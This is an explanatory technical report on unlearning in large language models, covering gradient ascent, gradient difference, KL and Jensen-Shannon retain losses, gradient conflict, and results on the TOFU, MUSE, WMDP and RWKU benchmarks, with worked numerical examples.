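# Balancing forgetting and retention in language model unlearning

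## What unlearning asks of a model

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the motives are mostly legal or protective. A person may invoke a right to have personal data erased, a publisher may object to a model that reproduces its books, and a developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and described the goal as removing the marked content from the model while keeping all other content. Either is trivial alone, since a model forgets everything if its parameters are randomized and loses nothing if it is left untouched, but doing both with one set of parameters is difficult.

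For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, so that no earlier training text could mention them. One is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer has trained a model on all 200 and must now remove what it learned about Montenegro while keeping what it learned about the other 199.

### How a language model learns

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the long list of numbers written θ, so that the tokens that really do come next get high probabilities. Cross-entropy measures how far the model falls short. For a text of T tokens it is

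L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ),

the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. As the probability approaches zero the penalty grows without limit. For question-and-answer data, Maini and colleagues count the tokens of the answer only, so the loss on Montenegro measures how probable the model makes "Historical Fiction", and the words around it, once it has the question.

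The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from θ, which lowers the loss a little, and repeats this over many small batches of text. Pretraining does this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the process from trained parameters on a far smaller collection of text, which is how the model learned about the invented authors. On questions about them, the open model Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, of 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after five passes through the data. Most of the unlearning methods discussed here are one more round of fine-tuning with a different loss.

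### The retrained model as the ideal

The forget set holds the examples whose content the model should lose, here the 20 questions and answers about Montenegro. The retain set holds the examples used during unlearning to represent everything the model should keep. The original model, with parameters θ0, is the model before unlearning. Ideally, researchers would compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, trained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model never learned about Montenegro, so it has no knowledge of her to suppress and has lost no other abilities through unlearning.

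Developers need unlearning because retraining is expensive. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call retraining too expensive to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving, and they interpret European data protection law as giving a developer 30 days to meet each one. Qiu and colleagues add that outside auditors cannot retrain a model whose training data they cannot get. Experimenters therefore compare original and retrained models on a smaller scale. They take a pretrained model that has not seen the material, fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain data together, and fine-tune another on the retain data alone. The first copy stands in for the original model and the second for the retrained one, though only the fine-tuning stage is redone from scratch.

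The comparison also shows that a model should still score above zero on questions about text it has forgotten. The retrained model of Lee and colleagues scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about news articles it had never seen, against 63.9 for the original model. Some answers can be guessed, and wrong answers share words with right ones. A method that pushes this score to zero has gone too far, and it may even have left a trace, because an abnormally high loss on a text can reveal that the text was once in the training data.

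Formal definitions usually define the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set. In practice it is a small sample, so a fair test has to include data outside that sample. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) therefore holds out 400 retain examples from the unlearning run, since no real developer could go through all the data worth keeping.

### One objective with two losses

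Most methods fine-tune the original model to minimise

L_f(θ) + λ L_r(θ),

where L_f is the forget loss, L_r the retain loss, and the retain weight λ sets how much protection counts against removal. Both losses are written throughout so that training lowers them. The oldest choice of forget loss is gradient ascent, for which L_f is minus the cross-entropy on the forget set: lowering L_f raises the cross-entropy, and Montenegro's answers become improbable. The simplest retain loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set.

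Papers differ in the sign they give the forget loss. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, use this report's convention but put a separate weight on each loss. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, write −L_f + βL_r, where L_f is the plain cross-entropy, so they describe training as maximising the forget loss. The training is the same under either convention. At each step the developer draws one batch from each set, computes the gradients g_f and g_r of the two losses, and moves the parameters from θ to θ − η(g_f + λg_r).

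The second term, for retention, is needed because a model does not store what it knows about Carmen Montenegro separately from everything else. The parameters that produce "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" also produce English word order, the habit of answering a question in a full sentence, and the genres of other novelists. Gradient ascent makes every token of that answer less probable, including "writes in the genre of", and because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point. When Xiao and colleagues applied gradient ascent alone to a set of biosecurity texts, the model's accuracy on a general four-choice exam fell from 59.8% to 24.7%, about chance level. Lee and colleagues stopped their run on news articles after a single pass, by which point the model scored 0.0 on the material it was meant to keep.

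### The inner product of two gradients

A short calculation shows whether a forgetting step will harm retention. Take a step down the forget loss alone, from θ to θ − ηg_f. If the step is small enough to treat the retain loss as a straight slope, the retain loss changes by about

−η (g_f · g_r).

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their parameter-by-parameter products. If it is positive, a small forgetting step also lowers the retain loss, and if it is negative, the step raises the retain loss, which researchers call gradient conflict. In that case, a small step that lowers the retain loss also undoes some of the forgetting, because the inner product is symmetric.

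If a model has only two parameters, with g_f = (2, −1) and g_r = (−1, 1), the inner product of the gradients is −2 − 1 = −3, and a forgetting step with η = 0.01 raises the retain loss by about 0.03. The combined step changes the retain loss by −η(g_f · g_r + λ|g_r|²) = −η(2λ − 3) and the forget loss by −η(|g_f|² + λ g_f · g_r) = −η(5 − 3λ). Both losses fall only if λ is between 1.5 and about 1.67. Joint progress is therefore still possible when the gradients conflict, but for a narrower range of λ. It becomes impossible when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which can happen on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither forgetting nor retention can improve without the other getting worse.

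Using gradient ascent to forget Montenegro should conflict with retaining knowledge of the other 199 authors. Montenegro's questions look much like the questions about the others, so ordinary training on either would push the parameters in similar directions. Gradient ascent reverses the push for Montenegro, which should also undo some of what the model learned about the others. By this reasoning, the knowledge most like the target is the most at risk.

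The test holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent from the current parameters. AdamW, the training algorithm used in both TOFU and MUSE, rescales each parameter's step, so the inner product of the raw gradients becomes a rough guide. The test also doesn't measure effects on anything missing from the retain batch. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model was trained to forget Isaac Newton using gradient ascent and a retain loss. The retain documents covered Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After five passes, the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace correctly but answered that it did not know Hinton's. After ten, it answered questions about all three men by repeating the word "Christmas", apparently a remnant of Newton's birthday.

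### What the benchmarks count

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and they use different definitions of forgetting. TOFU and MUSE add the knowledge by fine-tuning, so they can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge that models learned in pretraining, where no retrained model exists.

TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's de facto testbed, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of the 200 invented authors. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Maini and colleagues measure forgetting by a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance") divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. The "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that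 compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. A value below 0.05 means that the two models remain easy to tell apart. To measure retention, they use questions at three distances from the target: the invented authors to be kept, real authors, and general facts about the world. The "model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three scores on each of these three sets, so it comes near zero if any one of them does. None of the four methods they tried passed 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On the larger ones, the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

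**MUSE** uses real text. One part uses BBC news articles published after August 2023, split at random into articles to forget, to keep and to hold out. In the other part, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a fan encyclopedia about them, which is a harder distinction to make. MUSE has three criteria for forgetting. The model should not continue a passage word for word, it should not answer questions about the content, and its loss on the text should not reveal that the text was in its training data. Retention is measured by the model's score on questions about the material to be kept. Two further criteria test whether that score holds up as the forget set grows and as one removal request follows another.

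**WMDP**, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a proxy test of whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that border on such knowledge but leave out the worst of it. The questions are used only for testing. The forget set consists of biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A model counts as having forgotten if its accuracy is close to 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. To check the proxy, the researchers also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the public and withheld questions, both before unlearning and after it.

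Studies that use WMDP mostly measure retention with **MMLU**, a general exam of 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest probability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP with MMLU, and uses Wikitext as the retain set. An average over 57 subjects can hide a large drop in one of them. The method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP cut the biosecurity accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on the MMLU subjects of virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though introductory virology was among the things the model was supposed to keep.

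**RWKU** tests for this sort of damage. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as targets and supplied neither a forget set nor a retain set, arguing that nobody could track down every training document about a celebrity. The developer gets a name and can have the original model write texts about that person to train against. RWKU measures forgetting by the model's failures on 13,131 probes. More than half of these are adversarial; for example, some ask the question in another language or tell the model to play a historian. To measure retention, RWKU uses 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge, along with MMLU and tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

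The neighbour probes detect losses that MMLU misses. Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain loss to remove one person at a time from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. MMLU accuracy barely moved, from 65.7% to 64.9%, but the score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0. The score on the targets fell from 79.6 only to 41.9. So training only to forget need not ruin a model if the target is small and training stops early. When the same method was used to remove 30 people at once, the model began to collapse.

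## Gradient difference: training on retain data while forgetting

Gradient difference is the plainest objective with two losses. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary cross-entropy training on the retain set, so the developer minimises

−CE(forget set; θ) + λ CE(retain set; θ),

where CE is the average cross-entropy and λ is usually 1. Most later methods change one of these two terms or the way they combine, and researchers still use gradient difference as a baseline. *GRACE* (2026), for instance, gives both losses a weight of 1.0.

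### From private unlearning to TOFU

Papers usually credit the method to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), but their paper, *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, does not add gradient ascent on one set to gradient descent on another. Liu and colleagues imagined a service robot that learns to help with a person's medical treatment and must later forget it, leaving no sign that it ever learned. Their method trains a separate temporary network for each task the user might want forgotten, and deletes that network on request.

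The closest methods to gradient difference in their paper are two baselines they adapted from research on models that learn one task after another. After a request to forget, each baseline keeps training on stored examples of the remaining tasks and trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all classes on the forgotten task. This combines a forget loss with a retain loss, but the model can reach an even spread, whereas gradient ascent has no target to reach. Both baselines did badly on privacy. In a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits, the outputs of DER++, the better known of the two, were an average distance of 0.66 from those of models that had never learned the task. The distance between two models that had never learned it was only 0.07.

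Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, came closer to the present form. They fine-tuned image classifiers on retain and forget data together, reversing the sign of the forget gradient. They called this NegGrad+ and presented it as their own improvement on ascent alone. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of 100 training images between two classes, then used those images as the forget set. Averaged over three runs, the original model confused the two classes 92.0 times on the test images, compared with 69.0 for NegGrad+ and 18.3 for a retrained model. NegGrad+ made no errors on the retain data, so in this experiment it preserved retention but forgot too little. With language models, forgetting has mostly succeeded but retention has suffered.

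Maini and colleagues brought the objective to language models in January 2024 as one of four baselines for the TOFU benchmark. They called it gradient difference and cited Liu and colleagues (2022). They drew one retain example for each forget example, so that compute would grow with the size of the forget set rather than the whole training set. On the 1% split, five passes over the 40 forget pairs therefore use at most 200 of the 3,960 retain pairs. *GRACE* instead credits the objective to Yao and colleagues (2024). *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still counts TOFU among the most widely used benchmarks, and researchers now run it on newer models than the original Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5.

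### One update

Suppose that before an update, the model gives each correct answer token a probability of about 0.9 on questions about Carmen Montenegro and 0.95 on questions about the other authors.

1. The developer draws a batch of Montenegro's pairs and a batch of the same size about the other 199 authors.
2. The model takes each question with its reference answer and assigns a probability to every answer token, given the tokens before it.
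3. Averaging −log p over each batch gives two cross-entropies, about 0.105 for Montenegro and 0.051 for the others. With λ = 1, the combined loss is −0.105 + 0.051 = −0.054.
4. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out the slopes layer by layer from the output backwards, gives the gradient of the combined loss, g_f + λg_r.
5. The optimiser moves every parameter a small distance against that gradient, and the next update starts from fresh batches.

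The two goals are combined only in the sum at step 4. The procedure doesn't check that the retain loss has stayed the same, so the larger gradient mostly determines how the parameters change.

### Why the forget term takes over

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forget term tends to dominate the updates.

The last layer of a language model produces a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). Ordinary training therefore pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p, and gradient ascent pushes it down equally strongly.

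At the start, a forget token with probability 0.9 has a gradient of magnitude 0.1 on its logit, and a retain token with probability 0.95 has one of 0.05, a ratio of 2. As forgetting succeeds, the forget token's probability falls to 0.01 and its gradient rises to 0.99. If the retain token is still at 0.95, the ratio is now about 20. Under gradient ascent, the gradients grow as the model forgets, whereas in ordinary training they shrink as the model's predictions improve.

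Papers often explain the same effect with a factor of 1/p, which looks much larger than 1 − p but gives the same gradient with respect to the token's own logit. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* writes the gradient of the forget loss as 1/p times the gradient of p and attributes excessive unlearning to this "inverse confidence" factor, which is 100 at p = 0.01. The slope of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0, so multiplying it by 1/p gives 1 − p.

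| Forget token's p | Factor 1/p | Slope of p, p(1 − p) | Pull on the logit, 1 − p | Ratio to a retain pull of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 19.8 |

Both accounts are correct, but the gradient with respect to the logit levels off at 1 rather than exploding, and the problem is that it never decays to zero.

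Gradients can grow much larger at the parameters than at the logits. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* tracked gradient ascent on the 5% split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The inner product of the forget gradient with the ordinary training gradient on the same data went from about zero to −350,000, and was most negative between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. The inner product with the gradient on retained data was also negative, and on a similar scale. Since the gradient of a token's loss with respect to its own logit can't exceed 1 in magnitude, much of that growth must arise deeper in the network, either because the logits have become more sensitive to the parameters or because the gradients from many tokens have aligned.

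The retain term pushes back strongly only after the model has got worse on the retain data, because its pull grows as the probability of retain tokens falls. For example, the ratio comes back down to 2 only once a retain token's probability has dropped from 0.95 to 0.5, where its pull is 0.5. This may explain why Maini and colleagues saw gradient difference take a zigzag path, in which model utility first dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then slowly recovered while forget quality decayed. They attributed the zigzag to an unstable attempt to balance the two losses.

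The usual training safeguards don't correct the imbalance. Many developers cap the length of the gradient, but capping the combined gradient shrinks both parts by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradient sizes, so a large forget gradient also shrinks the steps that come from the retain gradient. A fixed λ can't balance the two tokens throughout training, because the λ needed rises from 2 at the start to 20 at the end.

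### A sum with no minimum

For a single forget token, L_f is log p, which has no lower bound as p approaches zero. If the model can keep making the forget set less probable while the retain loss stays bounded, the sum of the two losses has no minimum for any fixed λ.

This allows bad trade-offs. Suppose a forget token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. This has no noticeable effect, since the model was already very unlikely to produce that token, but L_f falls by 4.6. With λ = 1, the combined loss stays the same if a retain token's probability also falls from 0.95 to 0.0095, even though that destroys a correct answer.

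In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), gradient difference raised the cross-entropy on the forget data from 3.5 to between 30.6 and 34.7, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00007. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens gives a cross-entropy of only 12.4. At 30.6, the typical correct token has a probability of about one in 19 trillion, so the model suppresses the text rather than just failing to predict it. Yet the retain loss rose only from 4.94 to between 4.99 and 5.06. The forget loss can therefore keep growing with little effect on the retain loss, at least during training.

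The result therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Ji and colleagues call existing early-stopping rules fragile. In their comparison, they trained each baseline for ten passes and reported the pass with the highest forget quality. That is reasonable in an experiment, but forget quality compares the model with a retrained one, which a developer facing a real request doesn't have. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed a substitute for their own method, which also pushes the forget error as high as it can. They saved the model after every pass, measured the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, and chose the saved model whose error on the forget set was closest to that error. This rule needs no retrained model, but it does need held-out examples similar to the forget set, which may be scarce when the target is one person.

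### What the retain batch leaves out

Even with a perfect balance and stopping point, the cross-entropy retain loss would directly train only the model's predictions on tokens in the retain batch. Other knowledge benefits only if it depends on the same parameters in the same way. In the previous section's Newton example, knowledge of Geoffrey Hinton did not depend on them in this way.

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) analyses gradient difference for least-squares estimation and notes that the objective has no term that keeps the solution close to the original model. Even with the best possible λ, its error shrinks no faster than that of an estimator fitted to the sampled retain data alone, so using the original model brings no improvement in the rate. Language models avoid the worst of this only because unlearning starts from θ0 and stops after a few passes,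 which the objective itself does not require.

The protection a retain set gives varies widely. Xiao and colleagues compared gradient ascent with and without retain training on the two WMDP topics. On cybersecurity, adding the retain loss raised MMLU accuracy from 26.6% to 55.6%, close to the original model's 59.8%. On biosecurity, it raised MMLU accuracy by less than half a point and left the model at chance level. On RWKU, the ROUGE score on neighbouring knowledge rose from 5.7 to 15.5, compared with 85.1 before unlearning. The score on the forgetting targets also rose, from 3.1 to 10.7, so the retain loss restored some of the material that was meant to be forgotten.

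Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on 400 chunks of the Harry Potter novels, then made it unlearn them, with 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text as the retain set. Gradient ascent alone cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 66.9% to 35.6%, while gradient difference kept it at 58.3%. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text (the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better) rose from 9.8 to 48.1 after gradient ascent, but only to 15.8 after gradient difference. Training on the web text evidently preserved a good deal of knowledge that the text does not contain, but the model still lost more than eight points of accuracy.

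Cross-entropy can also overfit the retain data. The loss keeps falling until every correct token has probability 1, so training pushes up even a token to which the original model gave 0.95, and repeated passes teach the model the exact wording of the retain answers. The model can then score well on those answers while related knowledge decays. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common framework for running the benchmarks, warns that TOFU's evaluation reuses training questions, which may inflate the scores, so it adds paraphrased questions. A KL retain term avoids the push towards 1 by training the model to match the original model's probabilities.

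### The TOFU baselines

Maini and colleagues ran gradient ascent, gradient difference and gradient ascent with a KL retain term on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, using five passes, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001. Their fourth baseline trained the model to answer that it does not know. On the 1% split, utility stayed nearly level, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. With Phi-1.5, they also tried ten passes, but no method's forget quality passed the 0.05 threshold. On the larger splits, models began to produce gibberish after as few as two passes, even with retain data. When asked about an invented author's future plans, a model trained with the KL term wrote of a "series behind running running running".

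Methods that used retain data did better than those that did not. Gradient difference still damaged knowledge that was meant to be kept. As expected, the damage was greatest for the knowledge most like the target, even though the retain set contained that kind of knowledge. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, ROUGE fell steeply on both the invented authors to be forgotten and those to be kept. It fell less on real authors and hardly at all on general world facts.

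Maini and colleagues plotted these results as curves. Ji and colleagues later reran the baselines on the chat version of Llama-2-7B with λ = 1 and published numerical results. Each cell below gives forget quality, then model utility.

| Model | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 / 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ / 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.0 / 0.62 | 1.0 / 0.62 | 1.0 / 0.62 |
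| Gradient ascent | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.33 | 0.009 / 0.17 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.0002 / 0.05 |

On the 1% split, the retain loss makes almost no difference to utility. On the 10% split, the model keeps some utility with the retain loss and almost none without it, though 0.17 is still far below 0.62. The gradient-difference model also forgot too much on that split. Its answers about forgotten authors had a ROUGE score of 19.6 out of 100, about half the retrained model's 39.8. Part of the decline from left to right probably reflects the larger number of updates, not only the harder task. Ten passes over 40 pairs in batches of 32 come to about 12 updates, while ten passes over 400 pairs come to about 125.

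The rerun also disagrees with the original on the 1% split, where all three methods now exceed 0.05 on forget quality. Ji and colleagues picked the best of ten passes for each method, which favours high forget quality, and with only 40 questions the statistical test has little power to distinguish two models. Exceeding 0.05 on the 5% split is also weak evidence of forgetting. Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which can give it the same truth ratio as a retrained model. A utility of 0.33 with a forget quality of 0.11 is what one would expect from a model that has degraded a long way towards gibberish.

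The stopping point also affects the KL results. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* ran gradient ascent with a KL term for five passes on Llama-2-7B, with batches of 16, and found a utility of 0.54 on the 1% split and exactly zero on the other two. Ji and colleagues reported 0.35 and 0.05 on those two splits. Results with newer models are still inconsistent. With Llama-3.1-8B, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports utilities of 36%, 36% and 54% for the same combination on the three splits, and forgetting scores of 75%, 0% and 2%.

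Several later forget losses are bounded below, so their gradient on a forget token shrinks as the token becomes improbable, and the retain loss then has more influence on the update. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) scales the gradient-ascent gradient by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. In Ji and colleagues' experiments on the 10% split, replacing gradient ascent with NPO while keeping the same retain loss raised utility from 0.17 to 0.53. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) likewise kept most of the utility on TOFU by replacing gradient ascent with a hinge loss. The gain is not reliable, however. In Xiao and colleagues' WMDP runs, switching to NPO raised MMLU accuracy from 25.1% to 38.2% on biosecurity but lowered it from 55.6% to 46.8% on cybersecurity, with weaker forgetting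 on both.

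## Keeping the model's outputs close to the original

Cross-entropy on the retain set trains the model towards the exact words of the retain answers. A KL retain term instead trains it to match the original model's predictions at the same points in the text. It does this by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

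### The KL term, token by token

Take a question x about one of the 199 authors to be kept, with its reference answer y. At position t, the original model and the model in training both read the question and the first t − 1 tokens of the reference answer. Each then gives a probability to every token v in the vocabulary. If p₀ is the original model's distribution and p_θ the current one, the loss at that position is

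KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ_v p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p_θ(v)].

The retain loss L_r sums or averages this over all positions and examples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The reference answer serves only as context, since the formula does not depend on which token comes next. The retain data therefore do not need correct answers and can be ordinary prose.

The original model's predictions have to be available throughout unlearning. The developer can keep a frozen copy of the original in memory and run it on every retain batch, which needs no gradients for the copy but takes memory for a second set of parameters. Alternatively, the developer can run the original once in advance and store its predictions. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, one position takes 64 kilobytes and a million positions take 64 gigabytes. Storing predictions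 therefore suits small retain sets that the developer will use for many passes. NPO already compares the model with the original, so adding a KL term to it does not require a third model.

Yao, Xu and Liu introduced the term to language-model unlearning in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), adding it to gradient ascent in a weighted sum. In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues restate it in the direction given above, from the original model to the current one. Later work added cross-entropy on the retain set to the same sum.

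### One token under both losses

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the original model gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the reference answer continues with the first. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the three logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so training pushes the first token's logit up even though the model has lost nothing yet. The gradient of the KL term is p_θ − p₀, which is zero while the model's probabilities still match the original's.

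Now suppose that forgetting Carmen Montenegro shifts the prediction to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The KL term rises to about 0.085 and its gradient becomes (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which pushes the first token's probability back up until it reaches 0.7. Cross-entropy has a larger gradient on that token, with magnitude 0.5, and keeps pushing its probability past 0.7 towards 1.

Cross-entropy training on retain answers can push a token's probability above what the original model gave it, and this overshoot matters wherever the original model was unsure. Other tokens may begin equally good continuations, or the original model may not have known the answer, in which case cross-entropy teaches it something new. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the Challenger disaster. NPO with training on retain answers raised the score on the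 retain questions used in training from 27.7% to 76.5%, while the score on new questions about the same topics fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. JensUn, which matches the original model's outputs, left the two scores almost unchanged, at 26.9% and 36.0%. The methods also use different forget losses, so the retain loss may not account for the whole gap, but it is hard to explain the near-tripling of the score on the training questions without it.

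One weakness of the KL term is that it acts only once damage has begun. Its gradient is zero at the first update, so the forget loss alone determines that step, whatever the value of λ. The model then settles at some distance from the original. Suppose the forget loss pushes the first token's logit down with a constant gradient of 0.1. If the token's original probability is 0.7 and its current probability is p, the two gradients balance when λ(0.7 − p) = 0.1. The probability therefore settles at 0.6 with λ = 1 and at 0.68 with λ = 5, so a larger λ reduces the gap without eliminating it. Peleg and colleagues also observe that the KL term is slow to take effect in training, and they rescale the forget loss to compensate.

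Pan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They trained Llama-3-8B to forget harmful answers, using a weighted sum of gradient ascent, a KL term and cross-entropy on retain data. The update conflicted with the gradient of the KL term 22.32% of the time during training, but with that of the retain cross-entropy only 0.17% of the time. A loss with a small gradient has little influence on the update, so the two can easily conflict. Some of the conflict may also come from the cross-entropy term. If a token's probability has risen from its original 0.7 to 0.8, cross-entropy still pushes it up while KL pushes it down.

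### Direction, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers use both directions under the same name. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* and *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) both measure it from the current model to the original. In the example above, this direction gives 0.092 instead of 0.085. The choice makes little difference while the drift is small, but a large difference after heavy damage.

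JensUn and its successor JensUn++ use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. It is the average of KL(p₀ ‖ m) and KL(p_θ ‖ m), where m is the midpoint of p₀ and p_θ, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the logit of the correct token, to which the original model gave a probability of 0.7.

| Current prediction | Cross-entropy | KL, original to current | KL, current to original | Jensen-Shannon |
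|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| (0.01, 0.66, 0.33) | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the model has almost lost a correct answer. KL from the original to the current model pushes hard to restore it, while the other two divergences barely push, because their gradients contain the token's current probability as a factor. KL from the current model to the original responds more strongly when a nonsense token becomes likely. If the token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, this divergence pushes its logit down with strength 0.63, compared with 0.10 for KL from the original to the current model. KL from the current model to the original should therefore be better at stopping gibberish early and worse at recovering a lost answer.

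Jensen-Shannon is the gentlest of the four throughout, so it makes most sense with a forget loss that is also bounded. JensUn uses such a loss by minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output on the forget set and a fixed refusal. According to Peleg and colleagues, this pairing keeps the gradients of the two losses balanced, especially early in training.

JensUn gives every token of an answer the same weight. JensUn++ puts half the weight on the first token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, so in a five-token answer the first token counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8. In training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the reference answer, but in use it predicts from its own output. If its first token is wrong, it never reaches the later contexts in which training preserved its predictions. This is a plausible reason to give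 the first token more weight, but Peleg and colleagues' ablation study, which removes five other design choices in turn, does not test the weighting.

### Comparisons with retain cross-entropy

The evidence that KL works better than cross-entropy is more limited than KL's popularity suggests. Klochkov interprets the experiments in MUSE, and those of Yao and colleagues, as often favouring KL. In his own runs on the MUSE news articles, he combined gradient ascent with a KL term on general web text. The model scored 50.7 on questions about the articles to be kept, compared with 55.2 before unlearning and 0.0 for gradient ascent alone in the original MUSE experiments. It could also no longer continue the forgotten articles word for word. This shows that KL is far better than no retain loss, but Klochkov did not run cross-entropy on the same web text.

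*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares the two directly, using what it calls the G-effect. For a training objective L and a dataset D, the G-effect at a given step is

∇R(D; θ) · ∇L(θ),

where R is a measure of the model's error on D, here the cross-entropy. This is the inner product from the first section, with the sign read in the same way. A good unlearning objective should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else. Because it can be computed at every step and for each layer, it can locate damage that a final score only totals up.

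*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compares three retain terms, none with its own weight: cross-entropy, KL, and a penalty on changes to the network's internal activations. The comparison used NPO as the forget loss on the 5% split of TOFU, with Llama-2-7B. The activation penalty's G-effect was unstable. Cross-entropy and KL both helped retention, but KL helped more, so the paper recommends it as the default. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no summary number for the size of KL's advantage.

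That ranking is a little surprising, since cross-entropy pushes harder on the correct token in every row of the table above, and the G-effect also measures error by cross-entropy. Scale may partly explain this, because giving two different losses equal weights doesn't make them equally strong. The study also covers only one forget loss, one model and one split. The recommended term doesn't prevent serious damage, either. In the paper's main benchmark, NPO with KL on the same split lowered model utility from 0.63 to 0.53 and extraction strength on the data to be kept from 0.83 to 0.17. Extraction strength is high when the model needs to see little of an answer before it can complete the rest exactly.

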